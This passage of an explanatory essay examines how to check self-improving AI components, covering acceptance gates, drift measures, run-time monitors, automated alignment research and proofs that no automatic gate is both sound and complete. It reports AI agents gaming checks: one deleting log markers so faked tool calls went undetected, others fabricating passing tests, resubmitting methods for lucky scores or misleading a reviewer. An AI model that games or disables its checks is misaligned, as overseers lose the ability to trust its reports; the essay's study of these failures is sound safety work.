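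A separate experiment exposed a more serious problem, in which an agent passed a check by disabling it. In long sessions the language model sometimes wrote out an imaginary tool call and result, such as a set of passing tests, without running anything. Zhang and colleagues had the system evolve for 150 rounds to fix this. The agent's code attached markers to real tool calls, and the checker searched for those markers in the model's ordinary text, where they would show that the model was imitating a call. One agent got a perfect score after only two changes in its lineage, but the fault remained. Despite instructions to leave the markers alone, the agent had removed them from the logs, so the checker could not detect imitated calls.

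The archive stores each version with its parent, so the researchers could trace the perfect score to the edit behind it. A second agent reached 1.67 out of 2 without such a trick. The agents could not see the checking functions while changing themselves. Gaming was more common when the functions were visible, but hiding them was not enough to prevent it, because the checker still depended on logs that the agents' own code produced. A gate therefore needs evidence the component cannot produce or alter. At the courier company, drivers' real hours should reach the evaluator without passing through the planner.

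Ellen's warning that error correction leaves behind the harm it cannot detect applies here on a small scale. A perfect score after two changes was suspicious enough to make someone look closer, but a gamed score that rose slowly over a hundred changes might not have been. Even a complete record would then help only if somebody knew which part of it to read.

Later systems of this kind make much larger gains. In *Mendel Gödel Machine*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) let an agent compare its failures on several tasks, or its own attempt at a task with another agent's. In their own tests, changing only the code around a fairly small language model raised its Polyglot score from 50.8 to 93.3 percent. A company that reviewed its agents only when it changed the model would miss a gain of this size.

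### Fresh tests and measures of drift

*Self-Evolving Agent Harness* sets out a rule for admitting changes that deals with the problem of lucky scores. The gate judges each candidate on fresh tasks, which played no part in creating or choosing it. Let $m$ be the number of fresh tasks per round, $K$ the number of candidates per round, $T$ the number of rounds, and $\delta$ the chance of error that the engineers will tolerate over the whole period. If $\hat\Delta$ is the measured change in the failure rate, the gate accepts a candidate only when

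$$\hat\Delta + \sqrt{\frac{2\ln(KT/\delta)}{m}} < 0$$

With probability at least $1 - \delta$, no candidate that the gate accepts in any of the $T$ rounds is then worse on average than the version it replaces. But the gate would also turn away most small improvements. For a planner that proposes one rewrite a night for a year, with $\delta$ at 5 percent and 1,000 fresh tasks a night, the square root is 0.13, so a rewrite would have to cut the failure rate by more than 13 percentage points to be accepted. With 10,000 tasks a night, it would still have to cut the rate by about 4 points.

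The guarantee also covers only average performance. A rewrite that helps on 95 dry days and does harm on 5 snowy ones can pass, and *Self-Evolving Agent Harness* warns that an overall gain does not protect each group of tasks. The company would need a separate test for snow, so somebody would first have to know that snow matters. The guarantee also no longer holds if the company reuses its test tasks, even if it keeps them secret from the planner.

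A component can pass every comparison with its predecessor and still drift. Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *SAHOO*, therefore compare each version's answers with those of the first version. Their Goal Drift Index combines four measures of difference:

$$\text{GDI} = 0.38\,\Delta_{\text{meaning}} + 0.29\,\Delta_{\text{distribution}} + 0.21\,\Delta_{\text{structure}} + 0.12\,\Delta_{\text{vocabulary}}$$

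The drift index combines four weighted terms. The first is the distance between the numerical representations of two answers, and the second compares the spread of recent answers with the original spread. The third concerns length and layout, and the fourth concerns word choice. Sahoo and colleagues set the weights and a threshold of 0.44 in a small calibration run on examples that people had labelled for drift. The process stops if the index exceeds the threshold, if quality seems too likely to fall back from its earlier peak, or if an answer satisfies none of its constraints. It also stops when quality levels off, or after 20 cycles at the latest.

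They tried this with a small language model, Qwen3-8B, on 63 tasks of each of three kinds:

| Tasks | First quality score | Last quality score | Mean drift | Constraint violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 0.672 | 0.795 | 0.320 | 0 |
| Mathematics | 0.689 | 0.805 | 0.330 | 0 |
| Truthfulness | 0.678 | 0.704 | 0.354 | 170 |

Of the 170 violations, 91 were fabrications. The process could continue after them because the rule about constraints stops it only when every constraint fails.

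These results, which again come from Sahoo and colleagues themselves, give weak support for the method. In each cycle the system gave the model a new prompt with feedback on its last answer, which is hardly a self-change in the sense used here. They did not run the same process without safeguards, and only expect that it would have drifted more. The paper also gives two incompatible figures, 27.5 and 91.5 percent, for the share of tasks on which the process settled.

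More seriously, the index measures difference from the first version, which is a poor guide to danger. Suppose dropping the weather correction leaves the wording and layout of the planner's output unchanged, shifts its meaning by 0.02 and shifts the distribution by 0.05. The index is then about 0.02, far below the threshold, although drivers will work illegal shifts in snow. An excellent new answer to a question the first version got wrong, however, could raise the index a lot. The index could help engineers decide where to look, but it would make a bad gate on its own. Sahoo and colleagues add that if the first version is already misaligned, staying close to it may hide the fault.

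### Acceptance tests written beforehand

People who write tests after seeing a new version can easily end up with tests that it passes. In *Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems*, Soni (2026) requires the tests to be written first. In Antahkarana, Soni's open-source software for running agents, each new capability must pass tests written before it existed, and every older test runs again.

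An early form of the system may change only its own policy rules, such as the risk score at which it notifies a person. A change that makes a rule stricter can take effect automatically if it passes the tests, but a change that loosens a rule always needs human approval. The system must also predict the effect of each change, and the gate rejects the proposal if the prediction is wrong. In Soni's demonstration, the system lowered its notification threshold from 0.80 to 0.59, so it would notify a person more often.

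Under this rule, an unnoticed mistake should make the system too cautious, which is usually better than too permissive. But the rule works only where "stricter" has a clear meaning. A rewrite of the courier planner's travel-time code might raise some estimates and lower others, in which case no simple comparison could show whether it was stricter. Extra caution can also do harm, since a planner that refuses too many shifts might leave someone without medicine.

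A later version of this approach lets the system improve its own performance. The gate accepts a change only if externally checked answers show a strict gain and the change passes an adversarial test. The model's own confidence does not count as evidence, the tests must not be stale, and the system cannot edit the gate. Every accepted change must also be reversible in one step. In one run, a small model's accuracy on questions held back for testing rose from 20 to 70 percent. The gate rejected one candidate change that only made the model sound more confident and another that lowered accuracy.

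Soni also tests the checker. For each rule, he builds a deliberately broken version of the system's logic and confirms that the checker finds the fault. The courier company could do something similar with little effort by submitting a planner that is known to ignore snow. If the gate accepts it, the company learns before winter that its tests don't cover snow.

Soni calls his results self-graded, and the rise to 70 percent comes from a single run. His exhaustive checks cover small models of the surrounding logic, and the model of the self-improvement gate has only 72 possible inputs. The checks do not cover the learned parts of the system or prove that the full program matches those models. Soni has announced an open challenge for outside attackers but makes no claims about its results.

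### Why a new capability should not bring new authority

An agent that writes a new tool gains a capability, but it should not automatically gain the authority to use that tool on anything important. *Self-Evolving Agent Harness* calls for independent safeguards on learning, on privileges while the agent runs, and on consequential actions. If these safeguards are truly independent, wrongly accepting a tool doesn't also determine what it can access.

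*Self-Evolving Agent Harness* describes a coding agent that wrote its own tools for looking up and summarising many spreadsheet entries at once. With these tools, the agent made 3 tool calls on the first task instead of 13, but the task took about 55 percent longer. A separate series of tasks showed savings only from the second task on. A person approving each call would have had ten fewer chances to review what the agent was doing. Tying permissions to effects, such as which records an agent may change and how many, is safer than approving a tool by name.

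Similarly, Soni's system requires a single-use token for each action in the outside world, and each token covers only that action. The language model can propose anything, but only the control program can issue tokens. In Soni's own test, attackers' hidden instructions caused no real actions in 432 attempts. The fixed ceiling on authority in *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* has the same purpose.

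Such limits matter most when the component helps to build AI. Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026) report in *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* that research agents inside AI companies have insider-level access to the most sensitive code, data and models. They warn that someone who compromised such an agent could subtly influence future AI systems. An agent with that much access might also be able to reach the evaluator for its own successor, in which case the gate would no longer be outside the agent.

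Companies have little guidance on when to tighten these limits. In *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, Jackson asks which configurations call for stronger safeguards. The Institute for Security and Technology, where Jackson leads research on AI security, says there are no agreed signals for when self-improvement should trigger closer monitoring.

### Run-time assurance

Run-time assurance checks what a system is about to do while it is running, whereas a gate checks a version before it goes into use. The best-known form is the Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s for control software. An advanced, unverified controller is normally in charge, but a verified monitor can switch control to a simpler controller that has also been verified.

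The monitor has to switch while the simple controller can still rescue the situation. Let $R$ be the set of recoverable states, meaning those from which the simple controller can keep the system within its specification. In state $x$, the monitor allows the advanced controller's action $u$ only if

$$\text{Next}(x, u) \subseteq R$$

where $\text{Next}(x, u)$ contains every state that could result before the monitor's next check. If the system starts in $R$, each allowed action leaves it in $R$, and otherwise the simple controller takes over in time. The system therefore never breaks its specification. Nothing in this argument depends on how the advanced controller works, so that controller could rewrite itself every hour without weakening the guarantee. For a specification of this kind, the lost-guarantee reading is false.

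The courier company's natural fallback is to send the driver back to the depot. Before each delivery, a monitor adds up the hours already worked, the longest time the delivery could take, and the longest drive back afterwards. It gets both maximum times from a source that the planner cannot edit. Suppose a driver has worked 8.9 hours in snow, the next delivery could take 0.5 hours, and the drive back from there could take 0.7. The total of 10.1 hours would exceed the legal limit, so the monitor sends the driver back at once. If that drive takes at most 0.6 hours, the shift ends by 9.5. Some customers get their parcels a day late, but the shift stays legal even though the planner's estimate was wrong.

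The method needs a boundary that a simple program can check, and many specifications don't offer one. No program can calculate how close a conversation is to misleading a customer the way it can add up hours. The method also needs a fallback that is safe from every state in $R$. A van can usually go home, but a surgical robot can't simply stop halfway through an operation. The worst-case times also have to be right. If they are too short, a closed road could still make a shift illegal, and if they are very long, drivers will often go home earlier than necessary.

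### What rollback cannot undo

Rollback restores an earlier version of the software, but it cannot undo what the faulty version did to the outside world, such as an illegal shift a driver has already worked or an email already sent. Soni's one-step reversal has this limit. *Self-Evolving Agent Harness* treats the question of which consequences software recovery can deal with as part of the design. The limit hardly mattered in the Darwin Gödel Machine, because its agents worked only in isolation.

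The effects can also spread within the company's own software. Other programs may have learned from the planner's low estimates, and the records that the evaluator uses may now include routes that a faulty planner chose. Restoring the old planner doesn't correct either problem. Delay makes the repair harder. If the planner drops its weather correction in June and the first snow falls in November, about 150 later versions may have been built on the faulty one. The company must then give up five months of improvements or find a way to remove the bad change from every later version.

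A trial period reduces the damage from wrongly accepting a new planner. The company could run each new planner alongside the old one through a winter and compare its estimates with real times before letting the new one plan any shifts, which would be thorough but slow. It could instead let the new planner plan shifts of at most eight hours. If an estimate were then as wrong as the one in the snow example, where 9.6 hours turned into 11.6, the shift would last about 9.7 hours, and the company could roll the planner back before anyone had worked illegally.

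## The view that each generation can be checked like the last

Paul Christiano thinks every new AI system needs to be checked, and that it makes little difference whether people or earlier AI systems designed it. He defended this position against Yudkowsky in the comments below Arbital's entry on agents that don't improve themselves. Similarly, the courier company would do well to put a new planner through a trial winter even if one of its own engineers had written it.

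### Self-change as ordinary AI design

Christiano sees no meaningful distinction between "self-modification" and AI systems designing AI. Researchers already build AI with powerful software tools, and he expects the tools to improve, probably smoothly, until human involvement no longer helps. A better tool may increase or reduce people's control over the systems it helps to build, depending on the tool.

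His central claim compares two ways of reaching the same generation. Suppose people can align the AI systems of year $N$, and let $D_{N+1}$ be the difficulty of aligning those of year $N+1$. Christiano claims, in effect, that

$$D_{N+1}(\text{systems of year } N \text{ help design}) \approx D_{N+1}(\text{only people design})$$

On this view, aligning the next systems is not significantly harder just because earlier systems helped design them. The next systems may still be harder to align for other reasons, such as being more capable.

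Suppose the courier company uses an AI assistant to write planners. If the assistant does what the engineers intend, its planners need the same test in snow as planners written by an engineer. If it doesn't, the problem began before it wrote any planner. Christiano makes a similar argument to people who fear that AI systems will design new AI on their own initiative. He argues that once a system does things people don't want, people have already lost, and an uncontrolled successor doesn't make the loss worse.

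That argument overlooks small failures. An assistant that is slightly careless about weather does little harm until it writes the planner for every depot. Christiano allows that self-change could turn a local failure into a catastrophe if progress were extremely fast. Developers who had agreed to go slowly might find that their own project had produced a competitor that grew powerful or hid before they could react. He offered this as a guess at what Yudkowsky had in mind.

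Christiano therefore answers the lost-guarantee reading by proposing a fresh check of every new version, whoever wrote it. This gives little reassurance about a free component, because its safety would depend on whether it was aligned to begin with.

### Where Christiano and Yudkowsky part

Yudkowsky replied that aligning a rocket is harder than fuelling it. He thinks it extremely probable that AI systems that create other AI algorithms will help "not at all" with alignment. His main example is Eurisko, an early program by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat that could revise its own rules of thumb. It managed some self-improvement, but Lenat had to deal with every problem of control himself. Similarly, natural selection produced capable human brains without keeping them aimed at reproduction.

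These examples show that a process can produce capability without alignment. But nobody could ask Eurisko or natural selection for help with alignment, so the examples don't show that an AI system will be useless when people ask it for that help.

Christiano accepted some reasons why AI might help less with alignment. Researchers can test by experiment whether a new algorithm performs better, but they may be able to validate alignment work only by consulting a person. This becomes a serious obstacle if AI systems are so fast and cheap that human feedback is the main cost, or so advanced that people can't give meaningful feedback at all. A goal that depends on human judgement may also be vaguer and therefore harder to pursue. He thought these problems might give people a comparative advantage in alignment work, which is a much weaker claim than that AI wouldn't help at all.

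He also granted that failures can cascade, since AI-driven development may go through many more rounds of design and a failure in any round carries over into later ones. He doubted that today's researchers need to plan for a long series, since a few large gains in productivity would make present thinking about AI obsolete. But he agreed that having to maintain alignment through repeated redesign makes the problem materially harder, especially if the solutions depend on details of particular systems. This concession is larger than it looks, because an added difficulty that is insignificant over one year could be considerable over twenty, which is the worry behind the accumulation reading.

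The premise on which they part is how much AI will speed up alignment work compared with capability work. A simple calculation makes this concrete. Suppose that people alone would need $w_C$ months to build the next generation and $w_A$ months to learn how to align it, and that AI makes the two kinds of work $c$ and $a$ times as fast. Alignment is ready in time if

$$\frac{w_A}{a} \le \frac{w_C}{c}$$

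If capability work and alignment work each take people 12 months and AI makes both four times as fast, both take 3 months. In Yudkowsky's case, AI speeds up only the capability work, so the new system is ready after 3 months and the alignment work after 12. Christiano considered another case, in which alignment is the harder job and takes people 24 months. With AI's help, alignment then takes 6 months and capability work takes 3. Alignment would have been late without AI too, so in Christiano's words AI would just "make the game go faster".

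Christiano noted that any tool, AI or not, would create the danger in Yudkowsky's case if it sped up capability work and did nothing for alignment. Developers would then need an alignment method that already worked for much more advanced systems, or they would have to stop using the tool.

### How companies build AI in late 2026

AI systems already do much of the work on their successors. Claude, Anthropic's language model, wrote more than 80 percent of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026). The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, although Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. By September 2026 Claude was leading 26 percent of the company's model research and development. "Leading" means that Claude can complete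 most of a task from a general instruction, under human supervision, according to Fortune's *What is recursive self-improvement?* (2026).

People still choose most of the goals. Anthropic regularly asks Claude to speed up code that trains a small model. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. Claude does less well at deciding what to try next. Anthropic selected 129 moments when a researcher had gone down an unproductive path and had models propose a next step. Another copy of Claude, which knew how each session ended, judged whether the proposed step was better than the researcher's. It preferred Mythos Preview's step in 64 percent of these cases. In 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the models'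 steps only about 20 percent of the time.

Sarma and colleagues at the RAND Corporation found in October that no disclosed AI system sets its own research agenda or designs its own successors. They also found that companies do not systematically report how much of their research they have automated, or how much of a model's improvement comes from AI-generated ideas. Outsiders therefore have little evidence for estimating $c$.

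METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) fills part of this gap. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports the main result that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain this, and attributes most of the acceleration to AI.

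The estimate is less firm than that interval suggests. In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) points out that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 if one includes other companies' models. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. METR adds that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of the redacted evidence was open to several interpretations. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement published in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but said the details are commercially sensitive and could help other companies speed up.

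Companies also set thresholds at which a new model should prompt stronger safeguards, but these are hard to apply. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low. But METR thinks it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, and even with extensive private data it could not be more definite.

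These figures support Christiano's description of AI development as a gradual handover to better tools. They don't settle his dispute with Yudkowsky, because they measure progress in capability and leave $a$ unknown.

Anthropic itself is unsure what would happen to alignment if AI systems built their successors entirely by themselves. Well-aligned models might discover solutions that people have missed, or be wise enough to stop. Alternatively, the rare misalignment in present models could compound from one generation to the next, becoming more frequent and less well understood until people lose control. A simple model of this warning starts with a share $r_0$ of cases in which the first system misbehaves, and multiplies it by $k$ with each generation:

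$$r_N = r_0\, k^N$$

If $r_0$ is 1 in 10,000 and $k$ is 1.5, the share reaches about 0.6 percent after ten generations and 33 percent after twenty. If $k$ is 0.8, it falls to about 1 in 100,000 after ten. A good check on each generation would keep $k$ below 1, but Anthropic warns that people may be unable to build the tools that would tell them which trend they are on. (Experiments on drift, which come later, look for such trends in existing agents.)

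AI systems are also taking over some of the checking. Human code review has become a bottleneck at Anthropic, so an automated reviewer now reads each proposed change before it can merge. In a test on past changes, this reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on the company's website. That is useful, since engineers had missed those bugs. But when an AI system writes the code and a related one reviews it, the new generation is no longer checked in quite the way people checked the last.

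### Automated alignment researchers

If AI can do alignment work as readily as capability work, Christiano's position looks strong. In an early test published in April 2026, Anthropic had Claude agents work on the AI safety problem of how a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. The score was the percentage they closed of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers had closed about 23 percent of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97 percent in 800 hours of combined work, at a cost of about $18,000. The result did not carry over cleanly to full-scale models, and people had chosen the problem and the scoring.

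Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, ran a much broader test. They chose ten known failures, including deception, flattery of the user's opinions and compliance with disguised harmful requests. For each one they picked a small language model to repair. Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 then worked on it in parallel:

1. Each agent reads a survey of earlier research and the other agents' results, and proposes a training method.
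2. It describes the method in a short paper before seeing any result, so that it cannot adjust the explanation afterwards.
3. A monitor, also Claude Opus 4.8, reads the code. It rejects methods that use test data or copy the behaviour of a stronger model.
4. The agent trains the small model for about 30 minutes on one processor.
5. A separate program scores the trained model, and the agent starts again, for up to 48 hours.

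The score combined three to five safety benchmarks. On each benchmark $b$, where 1 is a perfect result, Chen and colleagues measured how much of the remaining gap the method had closed:

$$\text{closed}(b) = \frac{\text{score}_b - \text{baseline}_b}{1 - \text{baseline}_b}$$

They took the geometric mean of these fractions, which is zero if any of them is zero. A method that closed 60 percent of the gap on two benchmarks and nothing on a third would score zero, whereas an ordinary average would give it 40 percent. They also rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities. If the courier company scored its planners this way and included a benchmark for snow, a rewrite that gained nothing in snow would score zero, however much it gained on dry roads.

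For all ten failures, the top-scoring method also improved the model on a benchmark the agents never saw. The methods Chen and colleagues selected for further testing worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. These methods also reduced the bad behaviour in nearly all the tests with Petri, an automated audit that puts a model through difficult conversations. When agents optimised a single benchmark, their results did not generalise.

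The agents also did better than people, although the comparison was uneven. Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers, covering seven of the failures. The agents overtook the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average, at about $4 an hour compared with $150 for the researchers. But the researchers had at most eight hours each and could not revise an idea after seeing it tested, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues see this as a reason to divide the work, with people building the benchmarks, agents searching for methods and people refining those methods.

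One of their experiments comes close to Christiano's step from year $N$ to year $N+1$. They asked Claude Sonnet 5 to repair an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which scores slightly higher than Sonnet 5 on a general capability index (158 against 156). Sonnet 5 tried over 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best used only about 2,400 training examples and raised the model's alignment score to 65 percent, compared with 72 percent for the version Anthropic released after its full alignment training. So a weaker system achieved most of what Anthropic's own process did on this measure. However, the early version had already received some training relevant to alignment, and the score covers only the ten failures Sonnet 5 was trying to fix.

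These results make Yudkowsky's "not at all" hard to maintain, but a milder form of his view is still plausible, and Chen and colleagues themselves give reasons for it. Agents can't improve a score for a failure that nobody has discovered or that is too rare to measure. Some failures may appear only when a system works by itself for days, so each experiment would take far longer than 30 minutes. Chen and colleagues therefore expect that alignment may improve more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to get.

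Chen and colleagues also confirmed that agents cheated in 39 of the 1,601 methods, or 2.4 percent. In 26 cases an agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance. In ten it built training data that imitated a benchmark, and in eight it tried to mislead the reviewer about a forbidden plan. Some cases involved more than one of these. None of the 39 became a reported result. But Claude Opus 4.8 both did the research and reviewed the suspected cases, so it may have missed the same things in both roles. Chen and colleagues warn that an agent that tried harder to avoid detection could do more damage.

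### Research that people cannot easily check

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, argue that the hardest alignment work has no benchmark. They work at the AI Security Institute, a British government body, and they examine a plan much like Christiano's step repeated many times. People and Agent $N$ together produce evidence about Agent $N+1$, and use it to estimate

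$$P(\text{Agent } N+1 \text{ is not scheming} \mid \text{evidence})$$

where "scheming" means covertly pursuing a hidden objective. If the estimate is good enough, Agent $N+1$ goes into service and helps to assess Agent $N+2$. Bowkis and colleagues assume for the sake of argument that no agent sabotages the research. They think the plan could still lead people to deploy a dangerous system in the belief that it is safe.

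Their reason is that much of this research consists of tasks without clear criteria, on which human judgement is systematically wrong. One such task is deciding what a good score on an honesty test implies about a more capable model. People can't put that model in a position to do serious harm and see what happens, so they have to infer its behaviour from substitute tests. Later experiments correct such errors in physics, as they did with the belief that light travels through an invisible ether, but a developer might discover an error in alignment research only after deploying the system.

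Even correct results can mislead when people combine them. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each provide evidence against scheming but share a hidden assumption. If scheming and not scheming are equally likely at first, and each paper's result is twice as likely when the agent is not scheming, ten independent papers would reduce the probability of scheming to 1 in 1,025. If the shared assumption means that all ten together provide only as much evidence as one, the probability is still 1 in 3. Agents that share weights and training data are especially likely to produce evidence that shares hidden assumptions.

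Human researchers make such errors too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect AI errors to be harder to find. Training on human approval removes only the mistakes that reviewers notice. AI may also make mistakes that no person would think to look for. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to the model that it is being tested. The volume of work makes careful review harder, and some arguments may be too difficult for any human reviewer to assess.

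They see two ways forward, both with unsolved problems. Developers could train agents on tasks that are easier to judge and rely on the skill carrying over to harder ones, but they could not confirm that it had without judging the harder tasks. Or they could split a hard judgement into easier parts, perhaps by having two AI systems debate it before a human judge. Some parts would still be hard to judge, and existing methods don't handle the correlations between the parts.

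Chen and colleagues' results don't refute this argument, because the team deliberately chose failures that benchmarks can measure. Salvaggio describes similar evidence from capability research, an experiment in which agents tackled questions from unpublished AI papers and the papers' authors graded the results. The agents handled the engineering but failed to use feedback well or to abandon an approach that wasn't working. Poor research judgement may therefore hold back both capability and alignment work, which would favour Christiano's view, unless it is easier to detect in capability work.

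Bowkis and colleagues don't estimate how often undetected errors would occur, so their argument establishes a risk but doesn't show that the plan will probably fail. It also adds a condition to Christiano's step. Before Agent $N+1$ helps with the next assessment, people must establish that it isn't scheming and also that they can judge its research well enough to rely on it, because even an agent with good intentions could produce safety research that nobody can evaluate.

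### Missing frameworks and the option of waiting

Checking the next generation also requires some idea of what it might do. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026), Conitzer, an AI and game theory researcher, argues that people don't yet have clear frameworks for thinking about this. In October 2026 he took part in a working group that tried to list the conditions under which recursive self-improvement would make sense. Some of the suggested conditions were modest, such as fixing weaknesses in computer security. Others required a deep understanding of how to align more advanced systems, or assurance that the resulting AI would not take over most of the universe with space probes.

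He thinks the members disagreed because they imagined different outcomes. If the process doesn't simply fizzle out, he distinguishes three levels:

- AI remains much like today's but far better at tasks such as breaking into computers and proving theorems.
- AI acts independently in the physical world, running factories and robots, but still reasons in terms that people can follow.
- AI understands the world in ways that people can't grasp. Asking them for guidance would be like asking a dog whether to move to Japan or Turkey.

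Christiano's year-by-year check could in principle work at the first two levels. At the third, people would not know what to test for. Conitzer doubts that anyone has worked out which level to expect, but he doesn't argue that the third is likely, and one group's disagreement is limited evidence about the whole field.

Conitzer also objects to handing alignment research over to AI completely, which he says "seems a contradiction in terms", though he welcomes AI's help with it. Building the AI that takes over would be the last alignment work that people did, and any mistake in it would remain. Christiano's position allows for people to keep checking, but Conitzer doubts that they could keep up if the process were very fast or the judgements very complex. He points out that judges already tend to defer to simple programs that label a defendant "high-risk".

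Developers could instead refuse AI's help and go more slowly. Christiano called this approach "clearly doomed" unless the world became convinced that the situation was extremely serious, because competitors would use the more efficient methods. Conitzer's analysis suggests that this depends on the size and kind of the risk. Two developers each decide whether to start recursive self-improvement. Starting brings a developer a benefit of 1, and each process that anyone starts does expected damage $r$ to both of them. Their payoffs are:

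| | Other starts | Other waits |
|---|---|---|
| You start | $1-2r,\ 1-2r$ | $1-r,\ -r$ |
| You wait | $-r,\ 1-r$ | $0,\ 0$ |

Starting changes a developer's payoff by $1-r$, whatever the other developer does. If $r$ is below 1/2, both do better if both start than if both wait. If $r$ is between 1/2 and 1, each gains by starting, but both would be better off if neither did. This is the Prisoner's Dilemma that seems to underlie Christiano's pessimism. If $r$ is above 1, even a purely selfish developer loses by starting.

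The result changes if two processes are no more dangerous than one, for example because recursive self-improvement either always ends in disaster or never does. Each developer then gets $1-r$ if both start. With $r = 3/2$, each prefers to wait if the other waits and to start if the other starts, since the risk is then already present. Conitzer compares this to two neighbours in a house that may be extremely flammable. Neither would light candles if living there alone, but each may as well do so once the other has.

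In that case, developers could wait without acting against their own interests, if each could trust the others to do the same. That trust would be hard to establish. Anthropic says it would expect to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did so, but notes that training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos.

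## Can a gate tell a safe change from an unsafe one?

Each nightly rewrite is another chance for the courier company's gate to accept a bad version. If each accepted change has an independent 0.1 percent chance of breaking the specification, the chance of at least one break in 1,000 changes is about 63 percent. At one accepted change a night, 1,000 changes take less than three years.

More generally, let $r_n$ be the chance that the $n$th accepted change breaks the specification. The chance of getting through $N$ changes without a break is

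$$\prod_{n=1}^{N} (1 - r_n) \le \exp\Big(-\sum_{n=1}^{N} r_n\Big)$$

If the sum of the risks grows without limit, as it does when every change carries the same nonzero risk, a break is certain in the long run. If the sum is finite and no single change is certain to fail, there is some chance that a break never happens.

A finite sum doesn't make a system safe, though. Risks that add up to 3 make a break at least 95 percent likely. Risks of $0.001/n$ have no finite sum, yet it would take about $10^{434}$ changes for the chance of a break to reach the same 63 percent. Only the total over the years it uses the planner matters to the company. The failures may also be connected. If the 0.1 percent is the chance that the gate lacks some crucial test, that one gap would affect all 1,000 changes, and the total risk may stay close to 0.1 percent.

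### A program that is good only if the gate rejects it

A sound gate would keep every $r_n$ at zero. Ideally it would also be complete, meaning it never rejects a good change. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov et al., 2026) proves that no automatic gate can be both sound and complete for every possible change.

In this model, an agent is a program, and a self-change replaces the program $p$ with another program $q$. The gate $V$ is also a program. It takes $p$ and $q$ and always finishes with an answer, 1 for accept or 0 for reject. A very crude measure of quality is enough for the proof. A program scores 1 if it outputs 1 on input 0, and it scores 0 if it outputs anything else or runs forever. A change is good if it raises the score.

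Take an old program $p$ that outputs 0, so its score is 0, and suppose that a sound and complete gate exists. Someone could then write a program $q$ that works as follows:

1. It runs the gate on the proposal to replace $p$ with $q$.
2. If the gate accepts, $q$ outputs 0.
3. If the gate rejects, $q$ outputs 1.

If the gate accepts $q$, then $q$ scores 0 and is no better than $p$, so the gate isn't sound. If the gate rejects $q$, then $q$ scores 1 and would have been an improvement, so the gate isn't complete. $q$ needs access to its own text to run the gate on itself, and Kleene's recursion theorem guarantees that such a program exists. For the courier company, $q$ would be a planner that carries a copy of the gate and applies the weather correction only if the gate would reject the planner.

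The proof uses the crude score for convenience, but it works for any score that depends only on what the program does and takes at least two values, one better than the other. Whether the program meets its contract is one such score. Moser and colleagues also show that the result holds when a change replaces a single component of a larger system, as long as that component can determine whether the system is good or bad. Keeping the rest of the courier company's software fixed therefore doesn't help the gate.

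In 1953 Henry Rice proved that no program can decide, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given property, except in the trivial cases where every program has the property or none does. For a gate that judges one change at a time, the paper's theorem nearly restates Rice's, and the paper doesn't claim new mathematics. Its proof adds a concrete counterexample, which resembles a component that has learned what its evaluator accepts, a problem engineers already worry about.

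### Other kinds of gate

Moser and colleagues also prove that no program can search the planner's proposals and return a real improvement whenever the list contains one, even if it can read the code that generates the proposals. This rules out a fallback for the company, which may not need a verdict on every proposal. In their construction, the list starts with one special candidate, and everything after it is a copy of the old program. The candidate works out whether the search will return it, then outputs 0 if so and 1 if not. If the search returns the candidate, it has returned a bad program. Otherwise the candidate is a real improvement, and the search has failed to return the only one on the list.

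A gate that flips coins does no better, even if it is allowed to be wrong a third of the time on each proposal. If it always finishes, it can flip only a limited number of coins on a given proposal. An ordinary program could therefore try every sequence of flips and calculate the exact probability that the gate accepts. Rounding this probability to a yes or a no would produce a sound and complete gate without randomness, which the first theorem rules out.

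Hiding the gate's code makes it harder for a component to construct the candidate that defeats the gate, but that candidate still exists. The component may also learn to predict a hidden gate's decisions from its past ones. A gate with a memory can also be defeated, because for every state of its memory there is a candidate that defeats it.

The theorems concern only procedures that a program can carry out from start to finish, so they don't apply to a gate that consults a person. This isn't evidence that people would make fewer mistakes than a program.

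### What a time limit restores

The impossibility depends on judging programs by everything they would ever do. Moser and colleagues show that it disappears if the gate considers only a fixed number of proposals and judges each by what it does within a fixed number of steps $T$. The gate can then run them all. It returns only programs that improve this bounded score, and it finds an improvement whenever the proposals include one.

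The self-referring candidate no longer works, because it would have to run the whole search inside itself. The search runs many programs for up to $T$ steps each, which takes more than $T$ steps in total, so the candidate runs out of time and scores 0.

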